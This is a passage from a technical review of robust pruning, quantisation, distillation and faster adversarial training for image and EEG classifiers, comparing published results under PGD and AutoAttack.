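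A rule that needs no extra training can supply much of this benefit on CIFAR-10. LAMP, a technique from ordinary pruning, uses the sizes of the weights to calculate how many each layer should keep. Adding it to HYDRA raised a ResNet-18's robust accuracy at 99% sparsity from 45.84% to 50.07%, almost equal to HARP's 50.36%. On ImageNet, however, adding LAMP lowered HYDRA's robust accuracy at 99% sparsity from 10.01% to 7.78% under AutoAttack, while HARP reached 11.24%. Whether a fixed rule helps or harms robustness can therefore depend on the network and the data.

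The ImageNet results also limit what one can conclude from experiments on small images. The dense ResNet-50 had 28.79% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 4/255. HARP kept 22.57% at 90% sparsity, about six points less, and less than half of the original robustness at 99% sparsity. Clean accuracy fell from 60.25% to 34.62%.

### Pruning and regrowing during training

All the methods so far begin by training a full-sized network, which takes the most computation. *Sparsity Winning Twice* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) avoids this with Flying Bird, which trains a sparse network from the start. Flying Bird begins with a random mask and ordinary adversarial training with PGD-10. Every 2,000 training steps, it removes the portion of active weights closest to zero and activates the same number of absent weights. It chooses the absent weights with the largest gradients, since changing these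 should reduce the loss fastest, and starts them at zero. The portion it exchanges begins at 50% and shrinks over time, so the mask gradually settles.

A variant called Flying Bird+ also adjusts the total number of weights. If the gap in robust accuracy between training and held-out images widens in most of the recent passes, the method prunes more weights than it regrows. If the loss on held-out images stops changing, it regrows more than it prunes.

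That gap matters because adversarial training is prone to robust overfitting, where after a certain point the network keeps improving on attacked training images but gets worse on attacked test images. The table shows this for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under PGD-20. "Best" is the robust accuracy at the best point in training, and "final" is the robust accuracy at the end. The last column gives training FLOPs as a share of the dense network's, and the share for a single prediction is the same.

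| Network | Best | Final | FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense ResNet-18 | 51.10% | 43.61% | 100% |
| Flying Bird, 80% sparsity | 51.62% | 46.37% | 31% |
| Flying Bird, 90% sparsity | 50.97% | 48.10% | 18% |
| Flying Bird+, 90% sparsity | 50.88% | 49.27% | 9% |
| Small dense network, 20% of the weights | 49.04% | 44.18% | 9% |
| Small dense network, 10% of the weights | 46.81% | 45.48% | 3% |

Sparse networks lost less robustness than dense ones late in training, so their advantage is largest at the end. If the trainer saves the best version during training, which is easy to do, the sparse and dense networks are nearly equal, and the main benefit of sparsity is that it requires less arithmetic. Flying Bird+ uses about half as much arithmetic as Flying Bird at the same nominal sparsity, because the nominal figure is its starting sparsity and it removes more weights during training.

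The FLOP counts leave out every multiplication by zero. Most hardware doesn't skip them all, so the same training run on an ordinary graphics card may save little time. Choosing which weights to regrow also requires gradients for weights that aren't in the network, though only once every 2,000 steps.

Chen and colleagues also tried fixing the mask early. Their method, Robust Bird, starts with ordinary training, which takes less compute than adversarial training, and records which weights are smallest after each pass. Once that list stops changing much, it removes those weights and trains the rest adversarially. At 90% sparsity, robust accuracy peaked at 49.09%, about two points below Flying Bird. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, masks from ordinary training gave higher robust accuracy than masks from adversarial training, by up to 1.27 points at high sparsity.

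### Single weights or whole filters

Removing a single weight puts a zero in a large matrix, but ordinary hardware still multiplies the whole matrix. Piras and colleagues note that a network pruned this way gains only a limited speedup without dedicated hardware. It takes up less storage if the file lists only the remaining weights and their positions. Removing a filter shrinks the matrices, because the filter's output disappears and the next layer no longer needs the weights that processed it. The smaller network then runs faster on ordinary hardware. Still, 21 of the 26 methods that Piras and colleagues surveyed can remove single weights, and only 13 can remove larger structures.

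Filters are harder to remove without damage than individual weights, because removing a filter also removes its useful weights. In the HYDRA experiments, removing the half of VGG-16's filters with the smallest weights cut robust accuracy from 51% to 34.7%, and choosing filters by learned scores instead raised this only to 38.0%. Comparing the two kinds of pruning at equal percentages also exaggerates the difference. Removing half the filters from every layer removes about three-quarters of the weights, since each remaining filter also loses half its inputs.

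Removing filters gradually may help preserve robustness. In 2019 experiments, Sehwag and colleagues removed half of VGG-16's filters over many small rounds, and robust accuracy rose from 43.3% to 45.3%. The two dense networks were trained differently, so the number of rounds may not explain the whole contrast. Piras and colleagues report that earlier comparisons found negligible differences between pruning in one round and in several, but those comparisons used methods that remove individual weights rather than whole filters.

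HARP can prune filters if its size penalty counts FLOPs instead of weights. Zhao and Wressnegger found that robust ADMM did about as well as HARP at FLOP reductions of up to fourfold, but HARP did better at tenfold and twentyfold reductions. HYDRA's accuracy dropped sharply even at a twofold reduction.

### Does pruning beat training a small network?

With ordinary training, pruning may be unnecessary. Ye and colleagues cite earlier work in which a small network trained from scratch did at least as well as a network of the same shape pruned from a larger one. Their own adversarial experiments on MNIST gave the opposite result. The smallest network couldn't learn at all from scratch but worked well when pruned from a larger one.

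The difference on CIFAR-10 is smaller but in the same direction. In 2019, Sehwag and colleagues compared a VGG-16 with 90% of its filters pruned to an equally small network trained from scratch. The pruned network had 69.0% clean accuracy and 41.6% robust accuracy, while the one trained from scratch had 59.2% and 37.8%. When only half the filters were pruned, the gap in robust accuracy was 0.4 points. Pruning therefore helps most when the final network has to be very small, as the HYDRA comparison at 99% sparsity also suggests.

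These comparisons hold the number of weights or filters fixed, which can favour pruning. In Chen and colleagues' results, Flying Bird at 90% sparsity beat a dense network with the same number of weights by about four points but needed almost six times as many FLOPs. Comparing networks with equal FLOPs is fairer when computation is the concern. Flying Bird+ at 90% sparsity and a small dense network with 20% of the weights both used about 9% of the original FLOPs, and Flying Bird+ was 1.8 points better at its best. However, the small dense network would be much faster on a device that can't skip zeros.

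Pruned networks also usually receive more total training than small networks trained from scratch. A narrower copy of a standard network is a weak baseline, given Huang and colleagues' finding that the arrangement of layers can matter more than size. Pruning has a clear advantage over training that copy from scratch, but a small network designed for robustness might close part of the gap.

### What a common benchmark found

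The results above come from different dense networks, attacks and training schedules, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Piras and colleagues reviewed more than 50 papers and identified 26 methods for robust pruning. Of these, 15 prune after training, five during training and six before the main training run. Only nine of the 26 had any results under AutoAttack.

They found 11 usable implementations, of which ten could remove single weights and four could remove filters. They ran all 14 options on ResNet-18 and VGG-16, with CIFAR-10 and with SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, at three sparsities each. They tested the resulting 168 networks with AutoAttack at ε = 8/255 on the full test sets. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 after removing single weights, and includes two additional tests of plain magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights.

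| Method | How it chooses weights | ResNet-18, 90% | ResNet-18, 95% | ResNet-18, 99% | VGG-16, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | Learned scores and layer shares | 45.40% | 45.69% | 45.50% | 42.02% |
| Flying Bird | Pruning and regrowing | 46.49% | 46.10% | 42.02% | 40.49% |
| HYDRA | Learned scores | 43.34% | 42.45% | 38.80% | 35.56% |
| Robust ADMM | Constrained optimisation | 43.68% | 42.56% | 37.21% | 31.30% |
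| Robust Bird | Mask from early training | 43.35% | 44.60% | 37.08% | 37.46% |
| TwinRep | Trains each weight as a product of two numbers, which shrinks many of them | 42.93% | 41.47% | 36.10% | 38.49% |
| Li20 | Mask from FGSM training, then training from the original starting weights | 41.31% | 39.29% | 31.37% | 31.24% |
| MAD | Estimates each weight's effect on robustness | 41.10% | 38.96% | 29.26% | 25.90% |
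| PwoA | ADMM, then imitation of the dense network | 45.35% | 41.25% | 28.95% | 15.43% |
| RST | Mask on random weights, with no weight training | 14.31% | 16.76% | 15.16% | 14.80% |
| Magnitude pruning | Smallest weights | 39.69% | 37.57% | 30.04% | 27.52% |
| Magnitude pruning with LAMP | Smallest weights, with a calculated share for each layer | 42.19% | 39.94% | 36.98% | 33.07% |

Only HARP and Flying Bird stayed above 40% at 99% sparsity. Piras and colleagues suspect they lead because both give different layers different sparsities. Results for magnitude pruning support that explanation. With LAMP, which also varies sparsity by layer, its robust accuracy on ResNet-18 at 99% sparsity rose by almost seven points, enough to beat five of the ten specialised methods and come within a quarter of a point of two others. Piras and colleagues found that papers proposing elaborate selection rules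 rarely compared them with this alternative, which needs little computation.

HARP's results look almost independent of sparsity, but whether pruning appears to reduce robust accuracy depends on the starting network. The dense ResNet-18 had 49.48% robust accuracy, so the loss was about four points at every sparsity. In Zhao and Wressnegger's results, a TRADES-trained network with the same starting score fell to 45.53% at 99% sparsity, while their PGD-trained ResNet-18 went from 45.30% to 45.58% at that sparsity.

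The ranking changed on SVHN. HARP's ResNet-18 dropped from 45.95% at 95% sparsity to 34.42% at 99%, where TwinRep had 43.44% and Robust Bird 42.62%. On VGG-16, Flying Bird led at all three sparsities with 49% to 50%. Piras and colleagues had to adapt several programs to SVHN and sometimes couldn't train the networks, so they rely mainly on CIFAR-10. Even on CIFAR-10, their results for MAD and RST were about 5 and 15 points below the published ones, so the low scores of those two methods may partly be due to implementation problems.

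TwinRep was the best method for removing filters from CIFAR-10 networks. Its ResNet-18 had 44.30% robust accuracy with 90% of the filters removed, compared with 41.59% for HARP, 37.30% for robust ADMM and 28.56% for PwoA. TwinRep also did better when it removed 90% of filters than when it removed 90% of single weights, although the reverse is usually true. This is probably the most useful result in the benchmark for someone who needs faster predictions on ordinary hardware.

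Earlier papers had overstated robustness. Where a paper reported only PGD results on CIFAR-10, Piras and colleagues measured robust accuracy 1.7 to 6.4 points lower with AutoAttack at the same or a similar sparsity. Some of the difference arises because PGD is a weaker attack, but they also reran the pruning, so part of it may come from the training. Pruning doesn't seem to make PGD less reliable. In the HYDRA experiments, robust accuracy was lower under AutoAttack than under PGD by 3.6 points for the dense VGG-16 and 3.7 points for the 95% sparse version.

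A simple programming mistake can distort a robustness evaluation more than a weak attack does. Zhao and Wressnegger examined ANP-VS, a 2020 method with a reported robust accuracy of 56.21% for a pruned VGG-16. Its code rescaled each image to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, which puts many pixel values outside the range from 0 to 1. It then forced the attacked images into that range, which weakened the attack. When Zhao and Wressnegger instead scaled the images to the range from 0 to 1, the pruned network's robust accuracy was 31.10%.

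The best method also depends on ε. Piras and colleagues compared HARP, HYDRA and Flying Bird using an attack that searches for the smallest change that fools the network. A single run of this attack gives robust accuracy at every ε. HARP was the most robust at small ε, as its high clean accuracy would suggest, since clean accuracy is robust accuracy at ε = 0. Flying Bird typically led only in a narrow range around 8/255, the value most papers use, and HYDRA led at larger ε.

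## Do quantisation and distillation give small robust networks?

Unlike pruning, which removes weights from a network, quantisation keeps them all but stores each one less precisely. A b-bit format has 2ᵇ levels, usually evenly spaced, and quantisation rounds each number to the nearest one. Engineers may quantise the weights, the activations (the values that one layer passes to the next), or both. Distillation trains a separate small network to imitate a large one.

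### What rounding does to a perturbation

Suppose a 2-bit format represents activations between 0 and 6 using the levels 0, 2, 4 and 6. An activation of 2.7 rounds to 2. If an attack raises it to 2.9, it still rounds to 2, so rounding removes the perturbation. If the attack raises it to 3.1, it rounds to 4, so rounding increases the change from 0.4 to 2.

In *Defensive Quantization*, Lin, Gan and Han (2019) compared the first-layer activations of a wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 for clean and attacked pictures, with and without rounding to 3 bits. Rounding reduced the difference between clean and attacked activations when ε was small but increased it once ε exceeded about 3/255. The problem grows with depth, because an ordinary network amplifies a perturbation from layer to layer. A change too small to cross a rounding threshold in an early layer may be large enough to cross one later.

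Their remedy, defensive quantisation, adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\sum_{l}\|W_l^{\top}W_l-I\|^2$$

Here W_l is the weight matrix of layer l, I is the identity matrix and β sets the strength of the penalty. A layer with WᵀW = I preserves distances, so it can't enlarge a perturbation. The table gives accuracy in per cent under FGSM at ε = 8/255 for networks without adversarial training.

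| Activation precision | Clean, no penalty | FGSM, no penalty | FGSM, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 94.8 | 39.3 | 49.1 |
| 5 bits | 94.7 | 30.2 | 51.8 |
| 4 bits | 93.9 | 19.0 | 49.8 |
| 3 bits | 92.8 | 14.1 | 51.3 |
| 2 bits | 84.9 | 8.5 | 50.4 |
| 1 bit | 42.0 | 9.0 | 51.3 |

Without the penalty, rounding to 5 bits lowered robust accuracy by nine points but barely lowered clean accuracy, so testing only on clean pictures would not have revealed the damage. With the penalty, rounding helped slightly, adding at most 2.7 points to the 9.8 that the penalty alone added at full precision.

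FGSM is also a weak test. Under a ten-step PGD attack at the same ε, defensive quantisation raised robust accuracy only from 1% to 4%. When combined with adversarial training, it raised robust accuracy from 44% to 50%. Both the penalty and the precision changed in that comparison, so it doesn't show that rounding helped.

### False robustness at low precision

A rounding function is flat almost everywhere, so its derivative is zero there and an attack that computes gradients through it gets no direction to follow. *Securing LLMs in the Wild*, a 2026 paper on language models that run on local devices, notes that attackers can avoid this by preparing the attack on a full-precision copy and then using it against the quantised network. They can also use a straight-through estimator, which keeps the rounded values when computing the prediction but treats rounding as having a slope of 1 when computing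 the gradient. Lin and colleagues used this estimator.

Masking explains at least one striking claim for quantisation. Rakin, Yi and colleagues (2018), in *Defend Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples*, presented quantised activations as a way to make networks compact and robust at once. Their method passes activations through the tanh function, which flattens out at both ends. Lin and colleagues reproduced it with 2-bit activations in an adversarially trained ResNet-18:

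| Activations | Clean accuracy | White-box PGD | Black-box PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 83.47% | 50.51% | 65.58% |
| 2 bits, tanh | 81.60% | 71.03% | 61.57% |
| 2 bits, ReLU6 | 78.97% | 48.90% | 59.44% |

The tanh network appears 20 points more robust than the full-precision one under the white-box attack. But the black-box attack did more damage to it than the white-box attack did, which indicates gradient masking. With ReLU6, a common activation function that limits values to between 0 and 6, both the sign of masking and the gain in robustness disappeared.

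Gradients can vanish even when a network rounds only its weights. *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* (Gupta and Ajanthan, 2020) studied binary networks, whose weights are all +1 or −1. A binary ResNet-18 without adversarial training had 27% robust accuracy under PGD-20 on CIFAR-10, and still had 18% when the attack restarted from 20 random points. The full-precision network had 0%. More steps did not strengthen the attack, and black-box attacks did better than white-box ones.

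Overconfidence was part of the cause, as in the defence that Croce and Hein rescaled. When Gupta and Ajanthan likewise multiplied each network's final scores by a suitable constant and reran PGD, robust accuracy fell to 0% on all five binary-weight architectures they tested on CIFAR-10.

Adversarial training can make binary networks robust, though less so than full-precision networks, which use 32 bits per weight instead of one. Under the rescaled attacks, adversarially trained ResNet-18s had about 39% to 42% robust accuracy with binary weights, compared with 47% at full precision.

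Other favourable results also depend on limited attacks. According to *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness*, Wijayanto and colleagues (2019) found that quantisation could improve robustness, but they tested only FGSM, an iterative version of it and transferred attacks. Galloway and colleagues (2017) used PGD, but their binary networks rounded at random, which Lin and colleagues identify as another source of masking. *Breaking TinyML* (2026) cites work by Costa and colleagues in which 8-bit networks resisted some attacks better than full-precision ones. The attackers in that work saw either a network's confidence scores or only its answers, so the result is weak evidence about robustness to an attacker who has extracted the weights from a device.

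### An 8-bit test on brain recordings

In *AERIAL*, Rehman and Shafique (September 2026) checked these problems more carefully. They compressed networks that read an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity, and predict which of four movements a person is imagining. They used recordings from nine people and trained each network from three random starts, without adversarial training. The table gives accuracy under PGD-20 with five random restarts at ε = 0.005. This ε applies to standardised signals, so it isn't comparable with the values for images.

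| Network | Version | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEGNet | 32-bit | 57.39% | 22.83% |
| EEGNet | 50% of weights pruned | 58.38% | 23.60% |
| EEGNet | 70% of weights pruned | 25.96% | 24.01% |
| EEGNet | 8-bit, rounded after training | 57.42% | 22.57% |
| EEGNet | 8-bit, retrained with rounding | 57.45% | 22.52% |
| ShallowConvNet | 32-bit | 57.73% | 42.39% |
| ShallowConvNet | 50% of weights pruned | 57.47% | 42.12% |
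| ShallowConvNet | 8-bit, rounded after training | 57.60% | 42.08% |

Compression that preserved clean accuracy left robust accuracy almost unchanged. EEGNet had its highest robust accuracy with 70% of its weights pruned, but that pruning had reduced its accuracy to roughly the 25% expected from guessing, so an attack could do little further harm.

The versions differed more in how well attacks transferred between them. Rehman and Shafique divided the accuracy lost to a transferred attack by the accuracy lost to a direct one, so a ratio of 1 means the transferred attack is just as damaging. Between the 32-bit and 8-bit EEGNets, the ratio was at least 0.994 in both directions. It was 0.963 for attacks made on the 32-bit network and transferred to the half-pruned one, and 0.928 in the opposite direction. The gradients of the 32-bit and half-pruned networks also pointed in less similar directions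 than those of the 32-bit and 8-bit networks.

Pruning weakened transfer for all nine people, but the practical benefit is small. A ratio of 0.963 corresponds to an accuracy of about 25% instead of 23.6%, so an attacker who has only the original network can still cause nearly all of the accuracy loss.

The results also show no sign of masking, since attacks built on the 32-bit network did no more damage to the 8-bit one than direct attacks did. Rehman and Shafique then ran the 8-bit networks on a small computer for embedded devices, where 95% to 98% of predictions matched the simulation. The 8-bit ShallowConvNet was 26% faster than the original, but EEGNet took about twice as long because some of its layers still ran at 32 bits and the data had to be converted between formats.

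These results cover two small networks and one type of data. Precision below 8 bits may be riskier even without an attacker. In *Recti-Q*, Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin (2026) found that rounding an image classifier's weights to 4 bits lowered its accuracy by about one point on clean images but by 5.6 points on images with severely altered contrast.

### Learning from a robust teacher

In distillation, a small "student" network learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher". The teacher's probabilities carry more information than a label. They can show, for example, that a picture of a cat looks somewhat like a dog. Distillation doesn't create robustness by itself. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation*, a 2026 paper on distillation from two teachers, summarises earlier research as finding that robustness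 comes from adversarial training and that distillation can transfer it.

Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, confirmed that students of a teacher with ordinary training had 0% robust accuracy. Their own method, ARD, starts with a robust teacher T and trains the student S to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\alpha t^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(S_\theta^t(x+\delta),\,T^t(x)\big)+(1-\alpha)\,L\big(S_\theta^t(x),\,y\big)\Big].$$

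The perturbation δ comes from a PGD-10 attack on the student. KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, so the first term trains the student to give the same answer on the attacked picture as the teacher gives on the clean one. The second term trains the student to classify clean pictures correctly, and α balances the two. Dividing both networks' scores by a temperature t before converting them to probabilities makes the probabilities less extreme, and the factor t² compensates for the smaller gradients. Most of the experiments used α = 1, which removes the second term.

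The student was a MobileNet-v2 with 2.3 million parameters. One teacher was a TRADES-trained wide ResNet with 46.2 million parameters and 56.61% robust accuracy. The other was an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with 11.2 million parameters and 44.46% robust accuracy. The table gives the student's accuracy on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy measured under PGD-20 at ε = 8/255.

| Training method | Teacher | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
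|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | None | 80.50% | 46.90% |
| Distillation on clean pictures | ResNet-18 | 76.86% | 38.21% |
| Distillation on clean pictures | Wide ResNet | 85.6% | 21.69% |
| ARD | ResNet-18 | 79.47% | 50.22% |
| ARD | Wide ResNet | 82.63% | 50.42% |

ARD with the wide teacher improved both scores over adversarial training. Distillation on clean images transferred some robustness without attacking the student during training, but the result depended heavily on the teacher. The ResNet-18 student trained with ARD beat its teacher by six points, perhaps because that teacher was weak for its size.

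The published training times exclude training the teacher. On one graphics card, the student needed 41 hours for either ARD or adversarial training, and about five hours for distillation on clean pictures. The wide teacher performs about 70 times as many operations per prediction as the student, so training it adversarially with the same number of passes and attack steps would need about 70 times as much arithmetic, though the difference in hours could be smaller. The ResNet-18 teacher needs only about six times as much arithmetic as the student. Using it gave almost the same robust accuracy as using the wide teacher, but clean accuracy was three points lower.

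ARD therefore saves computation when the student makes predictions, but it adds computation to training unless a suitable teacher already exists. One teacher can be used to train many students, and anyone can download robust networks from public leaderboards to use as teachers.

### Newer methods and the choice of teacher

*Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) retested several distillation methods with AutoAttack. The teacher was a wide ResNet with 54.33% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. MobileNet-v2 had 45.11% after PGD training, 48.67% after ARD and 50.86% after the paper's new method, CGARD. For each picture, CGARD searches for one altered version that misleads the student and another on which the teacher is at least as confident in the correct class as on the original. It then trains the student to match the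 teacher's outputs on both.

Some of the gain over PGD training is possible without a teacher. Squeeze training, the method that produced the wide ResNet, has no teacher and gave MobileNet-v2 47.12% and ResNet-18 50.01%, which matches ARD's result for ResNet-18. CGARD beat squeeze training by 3.7 points on MobileNet-v2 and 2.5 points on ResNet-18, so a good teacher still helps, especially when the student is small.

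A more robust teacher doesn't always produce a more robust student. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) tested six distillation methods with teachers of up to 267 million parameters and divided the robust teachers into effective and ineffective ones.

Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trace the problem to pictures that the student is too small to learn robustly. They trained 60 networks of each architecture, using six training methods and ten random starts. All 60 MobileNet-v2 networks misclassified the same 8,979 of the 50,000 training pictures at their most robust point in training. For a wide ResNet, the number was 1,559. If the teacher is confident about such a picture, the student can match its answer only by memorising irrelevant details, which leads to robust overfitting. An uncertain teacher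 puts less pressure on the student to memorise them.

Lee and Chung prove this for a simplified two-layer student that they prevented from using one of the robust features. The proof shows that the mechanism is possible. Their experiments on real images support it, because a teacher's uncertainty on the pictures the student can't learn predicted the student's robustness. Someone choosing a teacher should therefore check how it behaves on those pictures, as well as its leaderboard score.

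### Compressing first and adding robustness later

Compressing an ordinary network and then making it robust requires neither a robust teacher nor a full run of adversarial training. Thorsteinsson and colleagues gave networks 20 passes of ordinary training, pruned their filters or quantised the networks to 8 bits, and then fine-tuned them adversarially for three passes. The table gives robust accuracy for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. By comparison, a full-sized network with 20 passes of adversarial training had 57.22%.

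| Original training | Compression | No fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Pruned | 0.00% | 0.00% | 56.99% |
| Ordinary | 8-bit | 0.09% | 0.01% | 60.03% |
| Adversarial | Pruned | 35.31% | 3.26% | 57.13% |
| Adversarial | 8-bit | 58.08% | 3.98% | 57.23% |

Three passes were enough to match the full-sized robust network. Quantising an already robust network did not reduce its robustness, which agrees with the EEG results, but ordinary fine-tuning afterwards destroyed that robustness.

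The larger experiments are less convincing. Under two of AutoAttack's four attacks, a wide ResNet had 20.77% robust accuracy after quantisation and fine-tuning, compared with 19.99% after full adversarial training. Both are less than half of what a well-trained network achieves. On CIFAR-100, the pruned and fine-tuned network had 11.88% and the fully trained one had 3.09%. This gap suggests that the full training was inadequate, and Thorsteinsson and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial training was suboptimal there. Matching or beating such weak baselines doesn't show that three passes can replace a strong defence.

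The time saved is also slightly less than the reported drop from 118 minutes to 10, because the 10 minutes leave out the original ordinary training. A PGD-20 training step needs about 21 times as much computation as an ordinary step, so 20 ordinary passes would add roughly six minutes. The total would still be about a seventh of the time for full adversarial training.

Adversarial fine-tuning may not always restore the robustness lost to compression. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) pruned filters from an adversarially trained ResNet-18 and fine-tuned it until its accuracy stopped improving. As pruning increased, robust accuracy fell much faster than clean accuracy, even when the fine-tuning was adversarial.

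## How is adversarial training made cheaper?

Most of the computation in adversarial training goes into the attacks. For each batch of pictures, ordinary training runs one forward pass to calculate the network's outputs and loss, and one backward pass to calculate the gradients for updating the weights. Each attack step adds another forward and backward pass. FGSM training, which uses one attack step, therefore needs two pairs of passes per batch, and PGD-10 training, which uses ten, needs eleven.

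An epoch is one run through all the training data. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, or 391 batches of up to 128. Over 100 epochs, ordinary training needs 39,100 pairs of passes, FGSM training needs 78,200 and PGD-10 training needs 430,100.

### Why passes, FLOPs and hours give different ratios

An attack step needs less arithmetic than an ordinary training step. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, count a forward pass as one unit and an ordinary backward pass as about two. An attack needs gradients only for the image, not the weights, so its backward pass takes about one unit. An attack step therefore takes about two units in total, compared with about three for an ordinary training step.

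The training used PGD-10 and TRADES, whose loss compares the outputs on clean and attacked images. The attack takes 21 units of computation, including one forward pass on the clean images, and the update takes six because it processes both versions. The total is 27 units, nine times the three units of an ordinary training step. PGD-10 without TRADES takes 23 units, or 7.7 times an ordinary step. Both totals assume that the program skips weight gradients during the attack, so a program that calculates and discards them does more computation.

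Measured time can differ from both counts. The table compares the counts with timings from *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019), *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) and *Ignition Phase* (2025). Each figure is a multiple of the figure for ordinary training.

| Attack in training | Pairs of passes | FLOPs | Measured time | Source of the timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
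| FGSM | 2 | 1.7 | 1.9 | Wong and colleagues |
| PGD-7 | 8 | 5.7 | 8.0 | Wong and colleagues |
| PGD-7 | 8 | 5.7 | 6.9 | Shafahi and colleagues |
| PGD-20 | 21 | 14.3 | 6.4 | *Ignition Phase* |

Wong and colleagues use as their baseline a method that needs one pair of passes per batch, as ordinary training does. Their timings match the pass counts closely. *Ignition Phase* reports 19.25 seconds for an ordinary epoch and 123.85 seconds for a PGD-20 epoch, a far smaller ratio than either pass count implies. Loading and preparing the images takes the same time with or without an attack, which could explain part of the gap. It could explain the whole gap only if this fixed work took up more than half of the ordinary epoch.

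### Free adversarial training

Shafahi and colleagues noticed that one backward pass can supply the gradients for both the weights and the picture. Their method, Free adversarial training, uses each backward pass for both purposes:

1. Add the current perturbation δ to a batch and run one forward and one backward pass.
2. Use the weight gradients to update the network.
3. Use the picture gradients to move every value of δ by ε in the direction that raises the loss, then limit δ to between −ε and ε.
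4. Repeat these steps until the network has trained on the batch m times, then keep δ as the starting point for the next batch.

The trainer divides the number of epochs by m, so the total number of passes is the same as in ordinary training. The drawbacks are that the network goes through the data fewer times and that each perturbation is computed with weights that have since changed slightly.

Shafahi and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a wide ResNet at ε = 8/255. Robust accuracy is under PGD-20.

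| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01% | 0.00% | 780 |
| Free, m = 2 | 91.45% | 33.92% | 816 |
| Free, m = 4 | 87.83% | 41.15% | 800 |
| Free, m = 8 | 85.96% | 46.82% | 785 |
| Free, m = 10 | 83.94% | 46.31% | 785 |
| PGD-7 | 87.25% | 45.84% | 5,418 |

With m = 8 repetitions, the network was about as robust as the PGD-7 network and took a seventh of the time to train. Increasing m lowered clean accuracy, and values above 8 did not improve robustness further.

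Free training also made it possible to train a robust ImageNet network on a single workstation. Shafahi and colleagues used four graphics cards for about two days, whereas an earlier group had used 128 cards. However, the ImageNet network was less robust than one trained with PGD. At ε = 4/255, a ResNet-50 had 31.8% robust accuracy after 3,016 minutes of Free training and 36.3% after 10,435 minutes of PGD-2 training.

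A larger network could make up the difference. Free training gave a ResNet-152 36.0% robust accuracy in roughly 7,200 minutes, about 2.4 times the ResNet-50's training time. That is still less time than PGD-2 needed for the ResNet-50, but the ResNet-152 needs more computation for every prediction. Free training was still in use in 2025, when *Defense That Attacks* adopted it to reduce the overhead of PGD.

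### One step from a random start

Wong and colleagues suspected that Free training works mainly because each attack starts from a perturbation other than zero. They therefore returned to FGSM, which researchers had dismissed as too weak for training, and gave it a random start:

$$\delta=\mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\Big(\eta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathrm{Uniform}(-\varepsilon,\varepsilon).$$

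The method adds random noise η to the picture x, takes one gradient step of size α, and limits the total perturbation δ to ε. It then updates the weights on x + δ. The next table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under PGD-50 with ten random restarts. All runs used the same techniques for faster training, described in the next subsection.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
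|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, start at zero, α = ε | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| FGSM, start from the previous batch's perturbation, α = ε | 86.02% | 42.37% | 12.2 |
| FGSM, random start, α = ε | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| FGSM, random start, α = 1.25ε | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| FGSM, random start, α = 2ε | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| Free, m = 8 | 78.38% | 46.18% | 20.9 |
| PGD-7 | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

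The random start takes almost no computation but completely changed the result. The step size mattered just as much, because with a step of 2ε the network suddenly lost its robustness to multi-step attacks during training, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting.

Wong and colleagues say their FGSM method is as effective as PGD training. That is true when it is compared with the 45.8% robust accuracy that Mądry and colleagues had published, but PGD-7 with the faster training techniques was 4.6 points more robust than the best FGSM network. The two methods were almost equal on MNIST, where a verification program proved that 96.8% of test digits were safe from any change of up to 0.1 for a small FGSM-trained network, and 96.7% for a PGD-trained one. Gradient masking can't explain this result because the proof doesn't depend on an attack.

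### How much of the saving came from the attack

Wong and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to 45% robust accuracy in six minutes, compared with more than 80 hours for the original PGD-7 program on the same hardware. Most of the difference was not due to FGSM. In the table below, "fast" means that they used their faster training techniques and the fewest epochs that gave 45% robust accuracy.

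| Method | Epochs | Seconds per epoch | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-7, original | 205 | 1,456 | 4,966 |
| Free, original | 205 | 198 | 674 |
| PGD-7, fast | 10 | 105 | 17.5 |
| Free, fast | 80 | 13 | 17.4 |
| FGSM with random start, fast | 15 | 25 | 6.3 |

The table counts each repetition of the data in Free training as an epoch. Overall, training time fell by a factor of about 780. The faster settings alone cut PGD-7's time by a factor of 284, and replacing PGD-7 with FGSM cut it by a further factor of 2.8. An FGSM epoch was four times as fast as a PGD-7 epoch, but FGSM needed 1.5 times as many epochs. Free training had no advantage over PGD once both used the faster settings.

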